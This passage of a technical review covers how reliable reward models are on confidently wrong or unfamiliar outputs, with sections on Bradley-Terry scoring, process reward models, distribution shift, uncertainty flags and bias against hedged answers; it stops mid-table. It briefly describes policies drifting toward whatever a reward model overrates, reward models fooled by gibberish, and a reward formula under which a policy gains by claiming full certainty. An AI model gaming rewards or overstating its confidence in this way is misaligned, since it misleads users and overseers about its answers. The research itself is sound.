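# How reliable reward models are on confidently wrong or unfamiliar model outputs

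## What does a reward model measure, and what counts as confidently wrong or unfamiliar?

A reward model is a language model that gives a piece of text a score for how good or correct it is. The text comes from a second language model, the policy, which writes by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (words or fragments of words) and picking among them. Reward models became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind ChatGPT. People compare a policy's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so its answers score higher. Developers now also use reward models in mathematics, programming and factual question answering, where they usually want correctness more than appeal.

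Having people check everything a policy writes would be too expensive, so a reward model mostly scores text that no one has checked. Answers in which the policy is confidently wrong and answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model are particularly worrying. Both descriptions are ambiguous, so experiments that sound alike can involve different errors. The score also carries less information than one might expect from a number on a scale.

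### Learning a score from comparisons

The standard recipe, as described by Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from an existing language model. Developers add a small output layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a text into a single number. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that people preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links the scores r(A) and r(B) to the chance that people prefer A:

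P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. If their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring response gets 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice people made. With a gap of 2, the loss is about 0.13 if the pair is in the right order and about 2.13 if it is in the wrong order, so badly misordered pairs account for most of the adjustment.

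The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 12 and 10 predict an 88% preference for the higher-scoring answer, and so do scores of −3 and −5. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes no predictions, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Training therefore sets no score that separates wrong answers from right ones. If both answers in a pair are false, training still raises the score of the less objectionable one. It also doesn't guarantee that a score of 3 means the same thing on a history question as on a chemistry question. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore advise treating such scores as relative rankings unless someone has validated them as more than that.

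*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the formula, including that preferences are transitive, that a single number can express them, and that it doesn't matter which annotator compared the answers. It says real data often violate these assumptions. An annotator who can't tell which of two answers is true will still pick one for some other reason, and the reward model learns from that choice as it does from any other.

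### What the different kinds of model predict

An outcome reward model scores a complete response. Liu and colleagues use the term broadly, for both the preference-trained model just described and models trained on answers marked right or wrong, usually by comparing the final answer with a key. Lambert uses it only for the second group and describes a common version that gives every token of a response the same label, so the model learns to estimate at each token the probability that the final answer will be correct. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this probability is meaningful on its own. But a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning is still labeled correct at every token.

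Process reward models score each step of a solution. In an experiment by Uesato and colleagues on grade-school mathematics, final answers were wrong about as often with an outcome model (14.8%) as with a process model (14.1%). Liu and colleagues report that, in the selected solutions, errors in the intermediate steps fell from 4.4% with the outcome model to 3.5% with the process model. Process models differ in what their step labels mean. Some labels record whether the step is correct. Others record its value, the chance that a solution continuing from that step reaches the right final answer. Developers estimate this chance by having a policy finish the solution many times and counting successes. An arithmetic slip that the policy nearly always repairs later has high value even though it is incorrect, and a valid step into a dead end has low value.

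A value model makes only this sort of forecast. Given the text so far, it predicts how much more reward the policy will receive if it continues. Lambert notes that its training targets usually come from the current policy's own continuations and shift as that policy changes, so the forecast is specific to that policy. This makes it a poor substitute for judging whether the last sentence was true.

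Generative verifiers write out a check of a solution before scoring it. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Verifiers*, observed that language models' wrong solutions often sound convincing, and that the usual classifier-style reward models are not very good at detecting them. They hypothesized that a language model needs to produce tokens in order to reason, even when it is only checking a solution. Their verifier therefore gives its verdict after the written check. The score is the probability it assigns to the word "Yes", averaged over several independently sampled checks. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same design applied to individual steps, with a written critique before each step's score.

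All these scores have broadly the same uses, but each use has different requirements. When a system samples N answers to one question and keeps the top-scoring one (best-of-N), the arbitrary constant in a Bradley-Terry score cancels out, because every candidate answers the same prompt. The constant does matter when a system uses a cutoff to decide whether an answer is fit to show at all. Steering a policy while it writes requires scoring unfinished text, which is harder for a reward model trained on finished answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes in response to the scores and drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates.

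### Confident in what sense, unfamiliar to which model

One example shows how the various meanings differ. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, for the premise of "Sam and Friends", an old American puppet show. The model replied that Sam was a small, yellow, furry dog who lived with a boy called Jimmy.

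The wording contains no hedging, so the expressed confidence is high, but that one sentence does not reveal the model's internal confidence. Suppose someone samples the model ten more times. If Sam is a dog, then a schoolboy, then a talking car, the model's probabilities are spread over many stories and its internal confidence is low, however firmly it words each one. Internal confidence is high if the yellow dog comes back every time. A policy can also combine high internal confidence with low expressed confidence, for example by opening every reply with "I'm not sure, but I think" and then producing the same dog all ten times.

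Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, draw this distinction between what they call intrinsic and linguistic uncertainty, and argue that current models are far from aligning the two. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, gave language models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages and compared four measures of confidence: the probability of the chosen option, how often the model chose the same option over repeated samples, the number the model stated, and its hedging phrases, which they converted into probabilities using native speakers' judgements. The option probabilities matched actual accuracy best, followed by recurrence, hedges and, last, the stated numbers. Studies that identify "confident errors" by the model's stated number may therefore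 be examining rather different errors from studies that use resampling.

"Unfamiliar" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which model the question is unfamiliar to. Kang and colleagues call a question unfamiliar when it needs knowledge that the pretrained model lacks. They measured unfamiliarity by sampling two answers per question from Llama 2 7B and averaging the number of false statements. The question about the premise of the first "Hobbit" film scored 0, the one about "The Whales of August" scored 3, and the one about "Sam and Friends" scored 6. These scores are specific to Llama 2 7B, so a policy that knew more about early television would get a different score for "Sam and Friends".

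A reward model has gaps in its own knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers to quiz questions were correct, and varied only the training examples that lay beyond the models' knowledge. When all of those examples were labelled "correct", the reward model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions drifted towards "correct", and when all were labelled "incorrect", they drifted towards "incorrect". The predictions therefore reflected the training labels more than the answers being judged. This evidence is old and comes from a small model, but it establishes that a reward model's gaps exist and need not match the policy's.

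Text can be unfamiliar to a reward model for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Liu and colleagues describe text as out of distribution when it differs from the reward model's training data in the style of the response, in the difficulty or phrasing of the question, or in its subject. The yellow dog answer is ordinary in style, since it reads like any other plot summary. A reward model whose training covered puppetry well could easily reject it, while one whose training never included the show would be scoring familiar-looking prose about an unfamiliar fact. A correct answer might instead identify the puppets after two pages of hesitant reasoning and self-correction. The policy may have written thousands of such texts, while a reward model trained on crisp summaries may have had none in its training data. So for the same question, an answer can be familiar to the policy but not to the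 reward model, or the reverse.

### Measuring whether errors get caught

A score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that 70% of answers scored 0.7 are correct. Calibration is undefined for a Bradley-Terry score until someone converts the score into a probability of correctness. Even a perfectly calibrated score may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give the example of a system that assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Calibration on a fixed test set may also not hold for a policy whose answers change. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) therefore compares rewards with the true correctness of 25,600 answers that a policy produced during a training run. The paper's own reward underestimated correctness by 0.04 to 0.06 throughout the run.

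AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Yona and colleagues found values of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 in the literature for detectors based on a policy's own confidence in factual questions. In their simulation of a policy that errs on 25% of questions, a detector with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of the right answers to bring the error rate down to 5%, and one with an AUROC of 0.85 still had to withhold about 28%.

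Bradley-Terry scores include an arbitrary constant for each question, which can lower the AUROC. For example, a reward model might score the right and wrong answers to one question 5 and 3, and those to another 1 and −1. It ranks both pairs correctly, so it would always pick the right answer in best-of-N. But when the four answers are pooled, the wrong answer that scored 3 outranks the right answer that scored 1, so no single cutoff separates right from wrong and the AUROC is 0.75.

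Two rates describe the behaviour of a reward model with a cutoff, or of a verifier that outputs only yes or no. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers it rejects. Papers usually treat a right answer as the "positive" case, so they call the catch rate the true negative rate, and their "false positives" are wrong answers that the model accepts.

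If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a verifier that accepts 95% of the right answers and rejects 20% of the wrong ones would accept 760 right answers and 160 wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The verifier judges 800 answers correctly, passing 760 right ones and rejecting 40 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 80%. Accepting every answer would also give 80%. Of the 920 answers it passes, 160 (17.4%) are wrong, compared with 20% before any checking, and half of the answers it rejects are right. Accuracy becomes more misleading as policies improve. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) notes that a rater who blindly accepts the output of a model that is right 90% of the time has an accuracy of 90%.

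Balanced accuracy corrects this misleading impression by averaging the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses it for mathematical proofs and solutions. The verifier above scores (95 + 20) / 2 = 57.5%, while one that accepts everything scores 50%. *VerifierBench* (2026) rescales balanced accuracy so that a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. On that scale, the verifier above scores 15.

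*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures a verifier's practical benefit by its verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the policy's own accuracy. In the example, the gain is 82.6 − 80, or 2.6 percentage points. Verifier gain estimates how much accuracy improves if the policy is resampled until the verifier accepts an answer. It tracked the measured improvement well across 144 pairings of policy and verifier, with up to ten attempts per question. The estimate assumes that the policy has some chance of answering correctly. Resampling can't help on a question where the policy gives the same wrong answer on every attempt.

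These figures don't show which errors the verifier caught. Suppose that if the policy were asked the same questions repeatedly, its answers would vary for 100 of the 200 errors, and it would repeat the same mistake for the other 100. A verifier that catches 40 of the varying errors and none of the repeated ones has a catch rate of 20%, as does one that catches 20 of each. Only separate catch rates for the two groups would distinguish these verifiers.

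## How much worse do reward models get on unfamiliar text, and can they tell?

A reward model's catch rate on one collection of answers may not hold for another in a different language, style or subject, because the training data may contain little that helps the model score it. Measured drops in performance on such text range from slight to serious, and in one case a process reward model's choices were worse than random ones. Researchers have also tried to make reward models signal when a text is unfamiliar, with partial success.

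### Why models that agree in testing can disagree in use

All parameter settings that fit a reward model's training examples well must give similar scores to text close to those examples. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* that the training objective puts little constraint on scores for text further away, so settings that fit the data equally well can disagree there. The reward model still outputs a score for such text, and that score looks no different from one for familiar text.

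Suppose the correct solution is also the neater one in every training and held-out pair. One reward model could learn to check the arithmetic and another to reward neat layout, and both would rank every held-out pair correctly. We would need a pair in which the correct solution is messier than the wrong one to tell the two models apart, and the data contain none.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. An arbitrary choice such as the random seed, which sets the starting parameters, can decide which model it returns. They distinguish this from cases where a misleading cue improves predictions on the training data, as with an image classifier for skin lesions that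 relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspected cancers. Two copies of that classifier should fail in the same way, whereas copies from an underspecified procedure fail in different ways. An ordinary held-out test can't show which of those copies is better, because they all do equally well on it.

Reward models with nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons can still disagree about which output is best. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, changing only the random seeds. At the largest size, the 25 reward models for summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each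 picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of those disagreements may have been between equally good summaries. But models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen summaries much lower than the model that had chosen them, so at least some of the models were misjudging the summaries' quality.

### Translated and scrambled summaries

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured how much worse a reward model gets on unfamiliar text. They tested a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on pairs of English summaries for which people had recorded a preference. They then machine-translated the prompts (which contain the text to summarise), the responses, or both into French, Spanish and German. Translation makes the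 text unlike the English training data but should leave most of the human preferences valid.

They measured accuracy (the share of pairs in which the model scored the preferred summary higher) and calibration error (the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and how often they were right).

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
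| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Before translation, the model was right 72.3% of the time, 22.3 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Translating the responses removed about 30% of that margin, and translating the prompts removed about 9%.

To vary the strength of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with varying probability. Light scrambling of the responses lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. Under heavy scrambling, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on untouched text, but LeVine and colleagues were unsure whether the human preferences still applied to summaries so badly damaged. Text that is only somewhat unfamiliar is more worrying. The translated responses fell in that range, with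 results similar to those for scrambling about 15% of the words.

Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues had expected. The model couldn't check a summary against a source made of random words, so it must often have ranked the summaries on their own qualities. That would explain why changing the responses reduced accuracy more than changing the prompts did. It also suggests that this reward model would be poor at catching a fluent summary that misreports its source.

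These figures come from one small model and one task. Unfamiliar text also does not always lower a score. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) showed that leading reward models can score meaningless text above good answers, although random strings of tokens scored low.

### Process reward models and unfamiliar working

In early tests, process reward models remained useful on some unfamiliar text. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a process model chose among 100 solutions to each of 224 science and mathematics questions from recently published exams, and it beat both an outcome model and majority voting. The paper describes these questions as a modest distribution shift. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) also tested reward models on solutions from different generators, after training them on solutions from a fairly weak mathematical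 model. Outcome models performed worse on the new solutions, while process models still helped select better answers, though by less than on solutions from the original model.

Reasoning models make the shift much larger. Reinforcement learning has trained them to write long working before they answer, with false starts, second thoughts and repeated checks. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a widely used process reward model, could guide three reasoning models and four standard mathematical models. The model being guided wrote five candidates for each step, ending each at a blank line, and continued from the one the reward model scored highest. The table gives accuracy without and with this guidance.

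| Policy | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard models** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30% → 36.4% | 66% → 68.8% | 24% → 25.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | 17% → 24.6% | 40% → 54.6% | 11% → 16.2% |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19% → 21.6% | 43% → 52.2% | 10% → 14.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11% → 18.8% | 36% → 48.0% | 11% → 19.5% |
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% → 48.4% | 74% → 72.8% | 34% → 29.8% |
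| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% → 46.1% | 72% → 70.0% | 15% → 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 24% → 41.5% | 54% → 49.4% | 15% → 14.0% |

Guidance helped the standard models in all twelve tests and hurt the reasoning models in eight of nine. Choosing among the five continuations at random would amount to ordinary sampling, so a drop means the process model chose worse than chance. Three of the eight drops are a point or less and could be noise. The one exception, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B's gain on OlympiadBench, is the largest gain in the table and doesn't fit the paper's summary that guidance consistently fails to improve reasoning models.

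Some reasoning models had little to gain. Qwen3-8B solved 74% of MATH-500 in one attempt and 75% when allowed four, so even perfect selection among four complete answers would have added only one point. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B had more room to improve on the same benchmark, solving 54% with one attempt and 65% with four, but guidance lowered its score to 49.4%.

Dontsov and colleagues looked for the cause with linear probes, which are simple regressions, here used to predict the process model's reward from its internal values at a single layer. They used 12,000 steps from each policy. On steps from standard models, probes on the early layers predicted almost none of the variation in reward, and only those in the second half of the network predicted it well. On steps from reasoning models, a probe on the second layer already predicted more than 60% of the variation. A reward this predictable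 so early in the network probably depends heavily on surface features of the text.

Dontsov and colleagues also split the values at a middle layer into separate features and found 50 that responded mainly to reasoning models' text. Forty of these responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and special characters. But the researchers had selected features that distinguish the two kinds of text, and formatting is an obvious difference between them. The analysis also doesn't show that these features affect the reward. A more direct test would be to reformat the reasoning models' steps without changing the mathematics.

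A process model that forecasts success can also be wrong about text that is perfectly familiar, because its labels describe a different policy. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of this forecast into two parts:

score − success rate of the policy in use = (score − success rate of the labelling policy) + (success rate of the labelling policy − success rate of the policy in use)

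Suppose the labelling policy succeeds from some prefix 80% of the time and a weaker policy succeeds 50% of the time. Even a process model that has learned its labels perfectly will score the prefix 0.8, which is 0.3 too high for the weaker policy.

Qiao and colleagues tested the effects of changing the problems and changing the policy, using mathematical problems with images. With the labelling policy unchanged, errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem and were much larger on a geometry collection left out of training. With a weaker policy, scores were too high on average even for familiar problems, and by a larger margin for unfamiliar ones.

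### Getting a reward model to flag unfamiliar text

A reward model's score can be uncertain for two reasons. Annotators may disagree about familiar kinds of text, and collecting more examples won't remove that disagreement (aleatoric uncertainty). The training data may also contain too little text of the kind being scored, which more data would fix (epistemic uncertainty). A flag for unfamiliar text should respond to epistemic uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) simulated the two separately and found that some existing methods struggled to register noisy labels, so a single uncertainty figure can be hard to interpret.

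The cheapest flag uses nothing but the scores. LeVine and colleagues borrowed the energy score from work on classifiers, whose raw outputs tend to be larger for inputs that resemble the training examples. For two responses with scores r₀ and r₁, it is

energy = −log(e^(r₀) + e^(r₁))

and a higher value marks the pair as less familiar. Scores of 4 and 2 give an energy of about −4.1, while scores of −1 and −3 give about 0.9, so the second pair looks more suspect. Both pairs have the same gap, so the energy score depends on the overall level of the scores, which comparison training leaves free. It works only to the extent that this level happens to fall on unfamiliar text. If the reward model badly overrates an unfamiliar answer, the high score makes the answer look familiar.

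In the translation experiment, the energy score separated shifted from unshifted pairs with an AUROC of 0.73 when only the responses were in another language, 0.63 when only the prompts were, and 0.77 when both were. A threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified about 71% of the other in the first two cases and 60% in the third. LeVine and colleagues chose the method because it needs no access to the training data, which developers often keep private.

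An ensemble uses the disagreement that underspecification produces. Developers train several reward models, score each answer with all of them and treat a wide spread as a warning. They can also lower the combined score when the spread is wide, for instance by subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. The spread can be misleading because Bradley-Terry scores contain an arbitrary constant, so two models could differ by 5 points on every answer to a prompt and still rank the answers identically. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

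Their ensembles of five reward models did improve the choice of summaries. According to a larger reward model, the summary chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with a shared pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining runs raised it to 90%. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of their errors, but a separate language model used as judge also favoured the ensembles.

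The main objection to ensembles is that models trained alike can make the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble, about half of its answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Training against any one of three of the five members pushed the assistant just as far towards lists. The ensemble gave little warning because its members gave lists similarly high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Pretraining the members separately reduces these shared errors, but it is expensive and did not eliminate them.

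Dropout can replace an ensemble and takes less compute. The developer runs one reward model several times, randomly switches off some of its internal values on each run, and measures how much the score varies. In an example from Song and colleagues, a process model scored a step with a calculation error at 0.85, with a variance of 0.032, and a correct step at 0.76, with a variance of 0.001. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score would give about 0.67 and 0.73, so the correct step would rank higher. Across two process models and two policies, on 50 questions, scores also varied more when the policy's text was unlike the process model's training data.

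Song and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, ordinary search loses accuracy in proportion to the number of steps, while a search that averages a growing number of dropout runs loses it much more slowly. One of these assumptions is that the average of those runs equals the true value. But averaging can't remove an error that every run shares, and Eisenstein and colleagues expect dropout to have the same weakness as the ensemble far from the training data.

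*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compared four approaches: two kinds of ensemble, dropout, and a Bayesian output layer. The Bayesian layer's uncertainty rises when a text's internal representation differs from the training comparisons in directions those comparisons seldom covered. Each method gave every answer a range of plausible scores, and a comparison counted as confident if the two answers' ranges didn't overlap. A good method should often be confident when it is right and seldom when it is wrong. No method was best across all model sizes, datasets and starting models, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence. All the final tests used RewardBench, a standard benchmark, so they provide little evidence about what happens as text becomes steadily less familiar.

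*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a process reward model to predict both a likely success rate and how concentrated the plausible rates are around it. The second prediction is meant to account for value labels that often rest on only a few continuations per prefix, since 3 successes out of 4 is weaker evidence for a 75% success rate than 75 out of 100. Both predictions are learned, so both have to extrapolate to unfamiliar text.

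Qiao and colleagues use an ensemble and give more weight to members that a second network predicts will be reliable for the given prefix. They then shift weight towards the lower scores to counter overestimation. The method improved both score accuracy and final answers on their benchmarks. But the combined score is still a weighted average, so it can't fall below the lowest member's score, and a faulty step that every member scores at 0.9 still gets 0.9.

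*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* proposes a separate model that predicts when a process reward model's scores are unreliable. This is closer to what a user needs than a measure of how unfamiliar the text is, but the separate model has to be trained on examples of unreliable scores, and new kinds of error may not resemble those examples.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

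An unfamiliarity flag estimates whether a reward model has grounds for its score, not whether the answer is wrong. Both right and wrong answers can be familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that 300 are unfamiliar to the reward model, including 90 of the wrong ones. Errors are then nearly twice as common among unfamiliar answers (30%) as among familiar ones (16%). But a flag that identified unfamiliar answers perfectly would catch only 90 of the 200 errors (45%), and it would also flag 210 of the 800 right answers (26%).

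Flagging unfamiliar answers is most useful when a system searches for high scores, because the search turns up odd answers that the reward model overrates. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal values on a policy's ordinary answers to grade-school mathematics questions. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those, so they used its prediction error as a measure of unfamiliarity and subtracted it from the reward. The policy, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, then wrote 512 answers per question, and they kept the one with the highest adjusted score.

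| Accuracy at 512 answers | Reward alone | Reward minus strangeness | Least strange answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks, including two that the small network had not seen in training. On those two, however, ignoring the reward model and keeping the least strange answer worked even better, although strangeness does not measure correctness. The reward model was evidently unreliable on those tasks.

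It did so by favouring answers that resemble what the policy normally writes, which is sensible as long as those answers tend to be right. When the policy repeats the same false answer in every sample, that answer is likely to register as familiar, and the network may penalise a rare correct answer in an unusual form more heavily.

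## Do reward models prefer answers that sound certain?

Wording can change a reward model's score even when the text is of a familiar kind and the answer stays the same. In experiments that varied only how certain an answer sounded, most reward models gave lower scores to answers that hedged or stated low confidence. The penalty can be large enough to rank an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one. That is a serious fault, but the error may still have lowered the wrong answer's score.

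### Hedges in an early reward model

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a reward model that the OpenAssistant project built on DeBERTa, a small language model. It scored replies to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?". Each reply was only an opening, such as "I think it's", with no city named. The openings came from 30 phrases that language models often use. In a separate trivia game, 25 people saw openings of this kind and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

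| Opening | Average score | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86.3% |
| Emphatic ("I'm certain it's") | 0.82 | 89.4% |
| Hedged | −1.86 | 9.5% |

People read both plain and emphatic openings as certain, but the reward model scored emphatic openings 3.2 points lower than plain ones. The model was therefore biased against hedging but not in favor of emphasis.

The human preference data behind this reward model also favored plain wording, but only slightly. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones, and emphatic wording appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%, respectively. Annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's 5.9-point gap implies that it would choose the plain opening more than 99% of the time. The test may explain much of the difference between the model and the annotators,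 because its replies break off before naming a city. Such replies are probably unlike most of the training data, and the reward model can judge them only by their wording.

Annotators may have had a good reason to rate hedged answers lower. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine language models from 2023 to express certainty or doubt, 53% of the confident answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. If preference data contain a similar difference, an annotator who can't check the facts will judge more accurately by penalising hedges than by ignoring them. Hedges seem to matter much less to people who can check the facts. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), human judges who had a reference answer were 87.0% accurate on hedged answers and 87.3% on answers without hedges. Language models acting as judges were biased against hedges.

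### Confidence figures and two remedies

An answer can also state its confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of preferred and rejected responses from RewardBench and added an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10. They then gave each response a random rating, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of a response differed only in the rating, reward models favoured the copy with the higher one, for both preferred and rejected responses. When the preferred response had a low rating and the rejected response had a high one, the models chose the rejected response far more often than they did without ratings.

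Every reward model in the study showed this bias, but it was weaker when the researchers left out the instruction asking for a confidence rating. The study also can't show whether the models reward high ratings or penalize low ones, because it never compared a response that had a high rating with the same response without a rating. A stated confidence of 2 out of 10 is a kind of hedge, so the result is consistent with the DeBERTa result.

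The bias can carry over to the policy. Leng and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In one version, they added the confidence instruction to some training prompts but left the reward model unchanged. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the calibration error of the policy's stated confidence was 0.55 in that version, compared with 0.47 after ordinary training. On grade-school mathematics, the calibration error was nearly the same in both.

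Their first remedy retrains the reward model. Each training example contains a preferred and a rejected response, each in a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy, and the loss is

−log σ(r(preferred, high) − r(preferred, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

where σ turns a score gap into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss falls when high confidence raises the score of the preferred response and lowers the score of the rejected one. It never compares the two responses with each other, so the method needs a reward model that already ranks them well. It also uses "rejected" as a stand-in for "wrong". In the mathematical data, two responses with similar ratings often reached the same answer by different routes, and training on such a pair would teach the model to favour doubt about a right answer. The researchers therefore kept only pairs with a large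 difference in rating, where the datasets supplied ratings.

The second remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward calculation. It removes the confidence figure, scores the bare response, and compares that score r̂ with a running average r̄ of recent scores:

reward = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the running average is 1, a response that scores 3 earns 4.6 when the policy states 0.9 and 1.4 when it states 0.1. A response that scores −1 earns −2.6 at 0.9 and 0.6 at 0.1. Higher stated confidence therefore increases both the gain from an above-average response and the loss from a below-average one. Stating 0 earns the running average whatever the response scores, and stating 1 doubles the score's distance from that average.

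The formula has two weaknesses. The running average covers many prompts, so the arbitrary per-prompt constant in Bradley-Terry scores doesn't cancel out. A wrong answer to a prompt with generally high scores can therefore count as above average, and the policy then gets more reward for stating higher confidence in it. The reward is also linear in s, so if an answer's expected score is even slightly above the average, the policy maximizes its expected reward by claiming complete certainty. Where the right answers are known, developers can avoid relying on a reward model's score. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one, so answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ).

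The table gives results for the Llama policy when it wrote out its reasoning, with the AUROC of its stated figures.

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K (grade-school mathematics)** | | | |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.26 | 0.52 | 73.9% |
| Retrained reward model | 0.19 | 0.55 | 77.0% |
| Changed reward calculation | 0.15 | 0.56 | 76.4% |
| **TruthfulQA** | | | |
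| Ordinary PPO | 0.47 | 0.59 | 41.1% |
| Retrained reward model | 0.43 | 0.57 | 43.7% |
| Changed reward calculation | 0.33 | 0.52 | 46.8% |

Each remedy reduced calibration error without hurting accuracy. But the policy's stated confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than guessing on GSM8K, and less well than before on TruthfulQA. A policy can reduce its calibration error by stating lower confidence on every answer, which seems to account for much of the gain. Combining the remedies gave a calibration error of 0.21 on GSM8K, worse than either alone. Raising the multiplier in the reward formula from 0.5 to 2 generally improved calibration but lowered the policy's score on Arena-Hard, a test of technical problem-solving, from 14.7 to 13.7.

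### Hedged right answers against plain wrong ones

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, retested DeBERTa alongside four newer reward models. One of these, Skywork-Llama-8B, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. For multiple-choice questions, they wrote right and wrong answers in two forms: "The answer is …" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". They argue that a reward model competent at the task should rank the four texts in this order:

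right and plain ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

The top of this order is debatable, since it gives a lucky guess more credit when the policy states it flatly. It is less controversial that a hedged right answer should beat a plain wrong one, and this comparison matters most for catching errors. The table shows how often the reward model scored the hedged right answer higher, before and after a correction to the model's internal values.

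| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BIG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
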